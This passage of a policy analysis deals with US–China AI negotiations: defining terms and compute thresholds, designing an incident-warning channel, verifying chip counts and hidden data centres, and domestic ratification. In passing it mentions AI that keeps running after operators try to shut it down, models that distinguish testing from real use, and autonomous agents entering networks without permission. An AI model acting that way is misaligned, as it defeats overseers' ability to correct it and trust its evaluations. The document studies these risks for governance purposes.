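The sixteen years of talks in Vienna may still have helped. Nelson notes that many scholars consider them crucial to the speed of the later treaty. Lynn Hansen, an American CFE negotiator, instead credited the INF Treaty and the 1986 Stockholm agreement, which had given the countries practice with inspections. No one can know how the later negotiations would have gone without the Vienna talks, so how much they contributed remains a matter of opinion.

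### A tank that joined the navy

Definitions became more important once the treaty existed. On November 18, 1990, the day before the signing, delegates in Vienna exchanged books of military data. According to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, American officials told President Bush that the Soviet figures left out between 20,000 and 40,000 weapons. Soviet diplomats replied that the army had destroyed or sold some of these and moved many others east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area the treaty covered.

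That dispute over facts faded within months, when American intelligence reduced its estimate of the gap to between 2,000 and 3,000. A dispute over categories was harder to resolve. The Soviet army had transferred three divisions to the naval infantry and given more than 800 tanks to a new coastal defence force. Soviet officials then argued that the treaty didn't cover naval units.

*Over my dead body!*, from the Federation of American Scientists, takes its title from the American negotiator James Woolsey's reply to the Soviet defence minister. Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate until the dispute was settled. In May 1991 Gorbachev sent a general to Washington with a compromise under which the naval units would keep their weapons, but the Soviet Union would count those weapons against its limits and make equivalent cuts elsewhere. All the signatories accepted the compromise in June.

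An AI agreement could have the same loophole. If it covered only models that companies train, a government could move a project into a military laboratory and say that the rules no longer applied. Negotiators should therefore define a model by what it is or can do, not by who owns it.

### When vague words help

Governments sometimes leave a term vague on purpose because they would not sign otherwise. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledged" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait considered Taiwan part of China, but did not say that it agreed. The two governments have argued over that wording ever since, but it let them build a relationship without first resolving Taiwan's status.

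The CFE negotiators used ambiguity too. A month before the signing, they hadn't agreed on what inspectors would inspect. The Americans wanted to count sites, while the Soviets wanted to count military units, because they often kept several at one site. The negotiators compromised by making the unit the object of inspection but letting inspectors enter the rest of the site, except for areas belonging only to another unit. The compromise caused trouble once inspections began, but it was probably worth making, because Bush had said he would not go to the Paris summit unless the treaty was ready.

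The treaty also set up a forum for such problems, the Joint Consultative Group. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, the group had to meet at least twice a year and could resolve ambiguities by consensus. Deliberate vagueness is less risky when the parties have agreed on who will resolve it later.

The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking used a vaguer term: it covered only theft intended to help companies, so both governments could go on spying for national security. But stolen designs for a jet engine could help both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer, and an investigator who traces the theft can't tell which use the thief's government intended. The agreement created a high-level dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline for raising problems, but no body to resolve ambiguities in the wording.

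The agreement may have done some good. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported far fewer break-ins by hacking groups based in China. But the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating it. Without the reference to intent there would probably have been no agreement, because neither government would have given up espionage.

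Vague terms are most useful when governments only need to tolerate a disagreement, and dangerous when an official has to decide quickly whether a rule applies. A summit statement can leave "responsible use of AI" vague, but the instructions for an emergency channel have to define "incident" clearly.

### Disputed words in the AI talks

The disagreement over the term "super intelligence" looks like the easiest of the vocabulary problems. Trump told reporters that "artificial" means fake, according to CBS News. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that he wants all American government documents to use the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but continued to use its own.

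The troop talks showed that two names for one subject need not cause trouble. Here they could, because researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that far surpasses humans, while Trump's term also covers other AI. A lawyer could argue that a channel for "super intelligence incidents" doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot used to attack a power station. A sentence in the agreement stating that both names cover the same systems would prevent this.

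Both terms in "secure and controllable" are ambiguous. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a translator has to choose between an AI system that doesn't cause accidents and one that foreigners can't tamper with. "Controllable" could mean controlled by the user, the developer or the state. Kimmel warns that an agreement carries little weight if the two countries define its terms differently. Negotiators could instead describe the particular failure they want to prevent, such as a model that keeps running after its operator tries to shut it down.

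The 2024 statement on human control worked better because it specified the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point as the White House's. The 2026 understanding has no agreed text, and even the American version varies. Besides the two wordings he used for military decisions and actions, Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

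One officer's approval to start a campaign would satisfy that last version, even if machines chose every target afterwards. A precise text would also have to say whether the human must have the time and information to refuse, because a person who has two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but has little control.

### Thresholds based on computing power

A numerical threshold seems to avoid these problems. Many rules for frontier AI use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, because developers can estimate this before they know what the model can do. CFG notes that the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations and that Biden's executive order, since revoked, set one of 10^26. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, says a rough consensus is forming, with South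 Korean rules using about 10^26 as a reference point and a Chinese standards framework placing a tier for advanced systems near the same level. It proposes an international band of 10^26 to 10^27, combined with evidence that a model's abilities go well beyond those of earlier models.

That band runs from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would be covered at the bottom threshold and exempt at the top one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24, a hundred times below the bottom of the band. These proposals have different purposes. A low threshold makes sense for stopping development, while a higher one may be enough to decide which models need testing.

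Negotiators would also have to agree on which computation to count. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a basic model and another 4 × 10^25 to improve its reasoning. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, exceeds a threshold of 10^26, but neither stage does alone. If the rule covered only the first stage, the company could avoid it by moving more work into the second.

A threshold based on computing power also becomes less meaningful as methods improve. If developers needed half as many operations each year to reach the same ability, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years and fall well below the threshold. Both CFG and GCSP therefore want regular reviews. CFG would base thresholds on both computing power and dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or copying itself, and would use expert judgement to set interim thresholds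 until better measurements exist. This would cover more of the models that matter, but it would revive disputes about how to test for those abilities, which are harder to settle than disputes about how many operations a model took.

### Defining an incident that requires a warning

The two governments need to define the incident channel before anything else they have announced, because officials can't staff or rehearse an undefined channel. They have to decide what triggers a warning, how severe the event must be, who reports it and how quickly.

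Experts have suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. GCSP's list includes stolen models, failed biological safeguards and "behaviors outside intended limits", a phrase that could cover almost any malfunction.

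Suppose five serious events happen in a year. Under a broad rule, officials might send 200 notices and catch all five, so 2.5 per cent of the notices would concern a serious event. Under a narrow rule, they might send ten notices and catch four, so 40 per cent would concern a serious event, but they would miss one.

If each notice takes 15 hours to assess, the broad rule requires 3,000 hours of work, or nearly two full-time staff. That work is worthwhile if the extra event could start a war. The bigger problem is that officials with 200 notices to read may overlook serious events. If they miss one in five, they catch only four, the same number as under the narrow rule, and if they miss more, the broad rule does worse. Sending 200 notices would also reveal a lot to a rival about which laboratories have weak security, so companies and intelligence agencies would resist the rule.

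The governments could reduce this problem by separating urgent warnings from a routine list they exchange every month. The table shows what such a compromise might look like.

| Element | Broad rule | Narrow rule | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any AI system acts outside its instructions | An AI system attacks a target in the other country | An AI system enters a network in the other country without permission, or someone steals a frontier model |
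| Severity | No minimum | Death or serious economic damage | Urgent if it involves infrastructure, government or military networks; otherwise on the monthly list |
| Who reports | Anyone who runs an AI system | The government, once it has confirmed the facts | The developer tells its own government, which tells the other |
| Time limit | 72 hours after discovery | After an investigation | A first warning within hours, and details within 72 hours of discovery |

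Triolo's trigger would have included the 2026 break-in at the Australian health portal, but Chan's standard of serious harm probably would have excluded it, since the Australian government believes the agent didn't reach personal medical data. Triolo's trigger seems better for a channel meant to prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, because the victim may be alarmed before anyone knows how much damage was done.

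GCSP suggests a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, which it says New York's RAISE Act already uses and which would match practice in aviation and nuclear power. The agreement would have to specify when the 72 hours begin. OpenAI discovered the Australian break-in almost eight weeks after it happened, so a deadline counted from the break-in would have passed long before the company knew about it. Counting from discovery would have required a report by August 14, nearly four weeks before OpenAI sent one.

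Even 72 hours is too slow in a military crisis. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its air-defence network may have to decide within minutes or hours whether an attack has begun. The first message should therefore contain little information, perhaps only that an agent has escaped, which network it may have entered and whom to call. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach the two countries' leaders.

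Sisson also divides incidents into accidents and deliberate attacks. This distinction is useful in an investigation but would be a poor basis for deciding whether to send a warning, because nobody may know the cause in the first hours. The 2015 agreement shows the danger of relying on intent. A rule that applies whenever an agent enters a network lets a government warn others without first admitting fault or proving innocence.

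Triolo says the American and Chinese governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and only then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Officials could work on both at once, but they should test the threshold's wording on past incidents before they sign. If teams from the two countries classify ten past incidents separately and disagree on four, the wording needs more work.

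### What scientists can settle

Joint groups of scientists can sometimes establish facts that governments would not accept from each other. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. They agreed that a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships could identify most explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban.

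The experts had based their conclusions about underground explosions on very little data, mostly from one American test. More American tests that October showed explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When the United States presented the new results in January 1959, the Soviet side resisted reopening the agreed report and suspected an excuse for demanding more inspections. The scientists had helped start the negotiations but had made no plan for what to do if their findings changed.

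A later group, the Group of Scientific Experts, worked more slowly and achieved more. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976, on a Swedish initiative, to design a worldwide network for detecting underground nuclear tests. Its members compared methods and exchanged data in large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Its mandate excluded judging whether the network would be good enough for a test ban, so the scientists did not have to address the most political question.

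Governments began negotiating the 1996 comprehensive test ban treaty in 1994. By then the group had much of the technical design ready, and the treaty's monitoring system drew on it. The treaty has never entered into force, but the system has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The group could not make governments want a ban during the 1980s, but its work was useful when they changed their minds.

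The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent for frontier AI, although it mostly reviews existing research and has no shared monitoring system. The second edition, published in February 2026, covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. It finds, for example, that pre-release tests often fail to predict how a model will behave in use, and that some models can distinguish testing from real use. Negotiators therefore have good reason not to treat one laboratory's test result as proof that a model is safe.

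The report can't settle everything the two governments need to know. It relies heavily on published research and company disclosures, so it can contain little about secret models. The second edition also appeared before that summer's break-ins by autonomous agents. Because the United States did not nominate anyone to the report's advisory panel, American officials may feel free to ignore findings that their Chinese counterparts quote.

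The UN's scientific panel on AI has broader official backing but a similar problem. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members, who include two Americans and two Chinese, serve in a personal capacity. They are supposed to summarize the evidence each year for the Global Dialogue, and their first summary was due at the Geneva meeting in July. Their mandate excludes military AI and bars them from prescribing policy, so they can't settle what human control of a weapon should mean.

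Both bodies can help governments agree on which dangers are backed by good evidence and what a test measures, but neither can decide how much risk is acceptable or tell one government whether another's intrusion was deliberate. Annual reports are also too slow for a technology that can change significantly in a few months.

A small American and Chinese technical group could fill part of the gap. Each team could run its own tests on the same open-weight model, which would reveal nothing secret about either country's best systems, and compare the results. If one team found the model much better at hacking than the other did, the teams could check whether their instructions, tools or scoring explained the difference. The teams should leave out specialist weapons knowledge and avoid judging whether the results justify a limit on training. They should also agree in advance on a date to revise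 their findings, so that neither government can treat new data as a trick, as the Soviet side did in 1959.

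## Establishing what can be verified

Two governments can agree on exactly what counts as a large training run and still be unable to tell whether the other is secretly conducting one. They may not need to solve this problem before they meet. In past negotiations, verification mattered most in determining what rivals would sign, and they often worked out the details after talks had begun.

### Enough to reassure without endangering

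The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and save money, but they usually don't. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections thorough enough to rule out secret cheating would also reveal things that could help the other side in a war. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a government could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

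In a model of arms control, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. For a deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state is deterred, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal.

The first requirement depends on five quantities:

- λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period
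- k is what the effort costs
- G is the cheater's gain from success, compared with what it gets if the deal collapses
- S is the extra value that the deal creates, which is the most the cheater can be offered for complying
- τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded

Leaving out the small discount for a delay of one period, monitoring can deter cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

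The left side is the chance that cheating ends the deal, multiplied by what the cheater then loses. Successful cheating also ends the deal, because the new weapon becomes known. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

Suppose λ is 0.2, k is 2 and S is 20. If G is 50, monitors need at least a 25 per cent chance of detection in each period. If G is 90, they need at least 75 per cent. A state that can safely accept only enough monitoring for a 50 per cent chance could make the first deal but not the second. Limits on AI that might give one country a decisive advantage are therefore harder to agree, since such AI would make G very large.

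The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether the two states were complying, they could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was, because they could increase monitoring as far as necessary. This is probably too optimistic for AI. The model assumes that arming uses up resources and has no civilian benefit, whereas limiting AI could also mean giving up useful medicines or software. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that they leave out deals that restrict valuable civilian activity.

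### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was trying to protect himself. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could hardly investigate the programmes without learning about his security.

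In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss this danger, which is good evidence that the fear was real. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without that fear Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. This is harder to accept, because Saddam planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, and American leaders might have wanted him gone whatever the inspectors found. The case still shows that a government may refuse inspections even when it has no banned weapons to hide.

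Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, because conscription gave a country trained reserves and factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak. Britain resisted them partly because its own stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

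The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without inspections.

Satellites weren't enough to verify the INF Treaty, because it covered smaller missiles on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them in its own factories. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, it proposed to monitor a single missile factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' objections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting military power.

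The American and Soviet negotiators were still arguing about inspections after they had agreed on the limits. They therefore didn't need a complete verification plan before they met, and the failed first round helped show which secrets each side most wanted to protect. Technical work done before negotiations can still save time, as the work of the Group of Scientific Experts did for the nuclear test ban.

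The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the theory important, but it has been tested on only a few cases, which its authors chose.

### What the 225 agreements include

Vaynman has counted about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year. They are only somewhat more common than wars between states.

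The count includes bilateral and multilateral treaties, bans on chemical and biological weapons, demilitarised zones, and agreements that ended wars. It also includes limits that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so rivals have freely agreed to restrain themselves less often than the total suggests. But it covers only written agreements, so it misses cases in which two governments quietly restrained themselves.

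Many of these agreements had little verification. Some relied on governments to report on themselves, which Vaynman attributes largely to political change inside the rival state. States can therefore reach agreements without inspections, though this limits what the agreements can safely cover.

### Where AI data centres fit

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies on two properties: how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration). Inspectors of a widely used technology are more likely to come across unrelated secrets.

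| Military use | Integration | Examples | Record of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Easy to distinguish | High | Warships, tanks, aircraft | Limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Low | Nuclear material | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | High | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology, satellites since 1970 | Almost none, apart from the biological weapons treaty |

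Satellites show how a technology's military and scientific uses can become harder to tell apart. Early satellites had few uses, and the superpowers could distinguish military models from scientific ones. By the late 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, the Americans refused, and neither side could devise a check that the other would accept.

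Vaynman and Volpe explain the missile limits of 1972 differently. They credit the Soviet Union's move from open launch pads to missile silos, which looked nothing like a civilian space centre. Both this change and better satellites probably helped, so the 1972 limits are weak evidence for either explanation.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the worst category, since its purpose may be visible only in its code. They are forecasting by analogy, because their data contain no AI systems and they excluded technologies that merely support weapons.

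Data centres are a mixed case for verification. A large one is easy to tell from a warehouse, but an outside observer can't tell whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, or whether the customer is a bank or an army. Civilian and military uses are also highly integrated. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, points out that the same cluster of chips may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and places such clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology.

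How easily an agreement can be verified depends on what it limits. A cap on the number of chips in each country resembles a limit on battleships, since inspectors can count chips without learning what they compute. A rule about what the chips may compute is harder to verify, more like a limit on drones. Negotiators would find it easier to start with the number and location of chips.

### What inspectors could check

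Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras without any new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as possible now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion and warns that most other methods need years of research.

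Inspectors could also locate a chip remotely by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,500 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could answer from somewhere else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes timing as new and remote video inspections as relatively established. It suggests trying out both to enforce export controls, which would provide useful experience for later agreements. However, Chinese officials may distrust equipment that the United States first developed to keep chips out of China.

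Checking what chips are doing is harder. The main proposals are:

- Accounting. A data centre records how it used its chips, and inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They need a computer that both governments trust not to leak the data.
- Restricted connections. Inspectors let perhaps 128 chips exchange data freely but allow very little data in or out of the group. The chips can still answer users' questions, but they can't efficiently join a large training run.
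- Monitoring the outside link. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the data that pass between a whole cluster and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.
- Secure processors. A tamper-resistant device beside each chip checks that its memory matches the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

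All of these methods apply only to chips that inspectors already know about. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and that only three companies make the special memory they need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

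Tracking new chips leaves out those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI estimates that companies have made 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. They think further work would trace many of the rest but still leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each.

### How small a data centre can hide

Researchers measure clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for a data centre that nobody has tried to disguise.

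| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Chance of finding it by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | An enormous cooling plant | Very good |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | Good |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Coolers like those on a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost none |

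The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that searches for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government hiding a cluster would also make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000.

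Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night.

Combining detection methods improves the odds of finding a hidden site. If satellites, electricity records and informants each had a 40 per cent chance of revealing it, and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed 78 per cent of the time. But a careful government would try to defeat all three at once, for instance by putting the cluster inside a guarded aluminium smelter.

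Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on how much computation an agreement allows. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would need about a month to reach 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would need almost eight years to reach 10^26. The strictest limits are the hardest to verify because a violator can exceed them with a cluster too small to find.

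Better training methods weaken any threshold based on computing power and make training runs easier to hide. After a tenfold improvement, a cluster of 1,000 chips can do what once took 10,000. Dispersed computing poses a similar problem, because several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together. Developers can also make an existing model more capable without a new training run by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

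Some proposals would therefore limit research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including methods for finding secret projects and monitoring organisations that do high-risk work. Research limits are probably the hardest to verify, because a researcher can memorise a better training method and take it across a border.

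### How long a country has to respond

Catching a violation helps only if the other country still has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in frontier AI development by a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it.

The follower needs more than six months to do this, because part of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. In Gan's example, it needs 12 months if it starts when the pause begins. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. After two years, the follower needs only 5.74 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

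For each country, let C be the value of cooperating, R the value of an open race, and T the value of cheating without being caught in time. Monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and w is the number of months in which a response would still work. The chance that cheating escapes detection for that long is e^(−mw). A cheater who is caught ends up in a race, so cheating doesn't pay if

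(1 − e^(−mw)) × R + e^(−mw) × T ≤ C

Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that deters cheating. The most a country will pay for is its gain from cooperating, C − R, divided by q, the cost of each unit of monitoring. An agreement is possible only if m can satisfy both conditions:

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R) / q

Gan sets C at 2.5, R at 1, T at 3.2 and q at 27. The logarithm is then 0.383, and the most monitoring either country will accept is 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.89 months, the shortest response time that can support an agreement. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months, after which the burden of adequate monitoring outweighs the benefit of cooperation.

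Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement possible for 31.8 months instead of 18.9, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. At the original cost, the agreement would be possible for only 10.9 months if the leader needed two months to restart its programme. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at that cost.

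Gan chose the values for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. If the winner were instead whoever first built AI better than top human experts, the leader in this example would still win after restarting on schedule. The monitoring cost covers only resources and omits the risk of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider central. Including that risk would probably shorten the agreement further.

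Monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating may also not be good enough to prevent it. At the start of Gan's pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters a rational government has only a 32 per cent chance of catching a violation in time. Monitoring with a 90 per cent chance would cost about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 that each country gains. A government that thought one successful violation could be fatal would want the 90 per cent chance, and might find no agreement worth the cost of monitoring.

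Whatever the exact values, negotiators should estimate how quickly a rival could catch up and update that estimate as data centres grow. Otherwise, an inspection schedule that is adequate in the first year could be useless in the third.

### When better monitoring means better spying

New technology can make an agreement harder to reach. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that the effect depends partly on whether a government can control what a monitoring tool collects and prove this to the other side. The host country can check where a fixed camera points, but not what a human inspector remembers. Small satellites make agreements more likely because they already observe from outside, so an agreement reveals little more to them. AI that analyses inspection data makes agreements less likely because nobody can be sure what else the analysis will reveal.

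Daley applies this to AI talks. Suppose a laboratory reports only how many chips it used each day. A rival could combine those figures with electricity data, job advertisements and satellite images to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store the figures and analyse them years later with better AI. A laboratory that expects this will disclose less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

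Evidence can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. In the 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections, the number of inspections each side proposed was partly a political judgement about risk. Daley also recalls a dispute about whether a country could muffle a nuclear test by detonating it in a large underground cavity. The technique was real but difficult. Opponents of a test ban stressed that it was possible, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do in secret. An AI agreement would face the same argument about hidden clusters.

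Daley's cycle is plausible, but it hasn't been observed in AI because nobody has yet negotiated an AI inspection agreement. In the INF talks, the cycle ran in reverse. Both governments became more willing to accept inspections when the Americans proposed a sensor that collected less information. Daley wants AI monitoring to work the same way, with tools that report little beyond compliance and a record that the inspected side can check. He doubts that any design can prevent all leaks.

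Before the talks, each government could at least decide what counts as "adequate" verification. It might require an 80 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips within three months. Opponents could still call that too weak, but they would have to explain which number should change and what the extra inspections would reveal about their own country.

### Which agreements can begin without it

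Many useful agreements need very little verification. Officials can compare a warning received through an incident channel with their own records, and governments can try out a testing method that the other side has shared. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states focus on managing how they use technologies such as AI, because harmful behaviour is easier to observe than possession. But this approach lets states respond only after the damage is done.

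But an agreement to give warning can be much more demanding than it sounds. Daley considers one in which each country announces large training runs in advance. This is a weaker commitment than a cap, because development can continue, but a country that relied on the announcements would still need a way to find runs the other hadn't announced.

Norms also vary in how much verification they need. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons needs little checking while neither government wants to break it, but a promise not to build a weapon that could win a war would need much more. The amount of verification should depend on what a government would lose if it kept its word and the other didn't.

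Binding limits on frontier AI are therefore the main agreements that must wait for verification, but governments can negotiate them while engineers develop the tools. They could also proceed in stages, counting chips first and adding limits on training once inspectors can check compliance. The table is a rough guide to what each kind of agreement would need.

| Agreement | What each government has to know | How it could find out | What has to be ready first |
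|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Whether a message is genuine and fits the evidence | A secure line, regular drills, records from the affected network | The line and trained staff |
| Exchange of testing methods | Whether a method works | Trying it on its own models or on a shared open one | Almost nothing |
| Norm that neither side wants to break | Whether the other side's incentives have changed | Public statements, military doctrine, ordinary intelligence | Almost nothing |
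| Advance notice of large training runs | Whether the other side has left any out | Chip registers, data-centre records, occasional visits | A trial of the records and visits |
| Cap on chips or data centres | How many chips exist and where they are | Factory tracking, counts on site, cameras, satellites | Access for inspectors and a count of existing chips |
| Limit on the size of training runs | What known chips are computing, and whether hidden clusters exist | All the checks for a cap, plus reruns of declared work and controls on data links | Tools that may need years of development |
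| Pause in frontier development | Whether secret work continues, and how long a response would take | All the checks for a training limit, plus interviews and protection for whistleblowers | The same tools, a plan for restarting, and regular updates as computing power grows |

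## Securing support at home

President Carter signed SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles and bombers, in June 1979. The negotiators had settled the numbers, the definitions and the checks, but about six months later Carter gave up on getting the treaty through the Senate. An AI agreement could end the same way, so before the talks each government has to work out what people at home and in the rival country would accept.

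### The two-level game

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each also has to win over legislators, ministries, generals, companies or voters at home. Putnam calls winning them over "ratification", even when there is no vote.

A government's win-set is the set of international agreements it could get accepted at home. People at home can only accept or reject what the negotiators bring back, because any change would reopen the talks. A deal therefore has to be in both governments' win-sets.

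Suppose negotiators rate the intrusiveness of AI inspections from 0 (no inspections) to 10 (inspectors may go anywhere). Country A's win-set, the range of deals it could get accepted at home, is 2 to 5. Country B worries more about cheating and could accept anything from 4 to 8, so the two can agree on 4 to 5. Then a newspaper in country A reveals that a visiting inspector copied secret chip designs, and the legislature refuses anything above 3. Country A's win-set is now 2 to 3, so no deal is possible, even though the danger from AI hasn't changed.

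A milder reaction would have helped country A. If its legislature had refused anything above 4, the only possible deal would have been 4, the lightest inspections that country B could accept. Country A's negotiator could honestly have said that 5 was impossible. American negotiators used this argument in the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, when the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But the tactic is risky because nobody knows exactly where the limits are. A negotiator who exaggerates the opposition at home may get better terms, or may convince the other side that further talks are pointless.

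A leader with a small win-set is also more likely to sign an agreement and then fail to deliver it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. Inspections can deter a government from cheating, but they don't help one that wants to comply but is unable to.

Putnam expects self-sufficient countries to have smaller win-sets, because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail. This is discouraging for AI negotiations, since the United States and China depend less on foreign AI than other countries do.

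Foreign pressure can sometimes make a win-set larger. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but couldn't get it adopted alone. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, acted reluctant in public and "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. American officials invited their foreign counterparts to press them harder on oil. Negotiators on AI could look for similar allies inside the other government.

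### Sixty-seven senators

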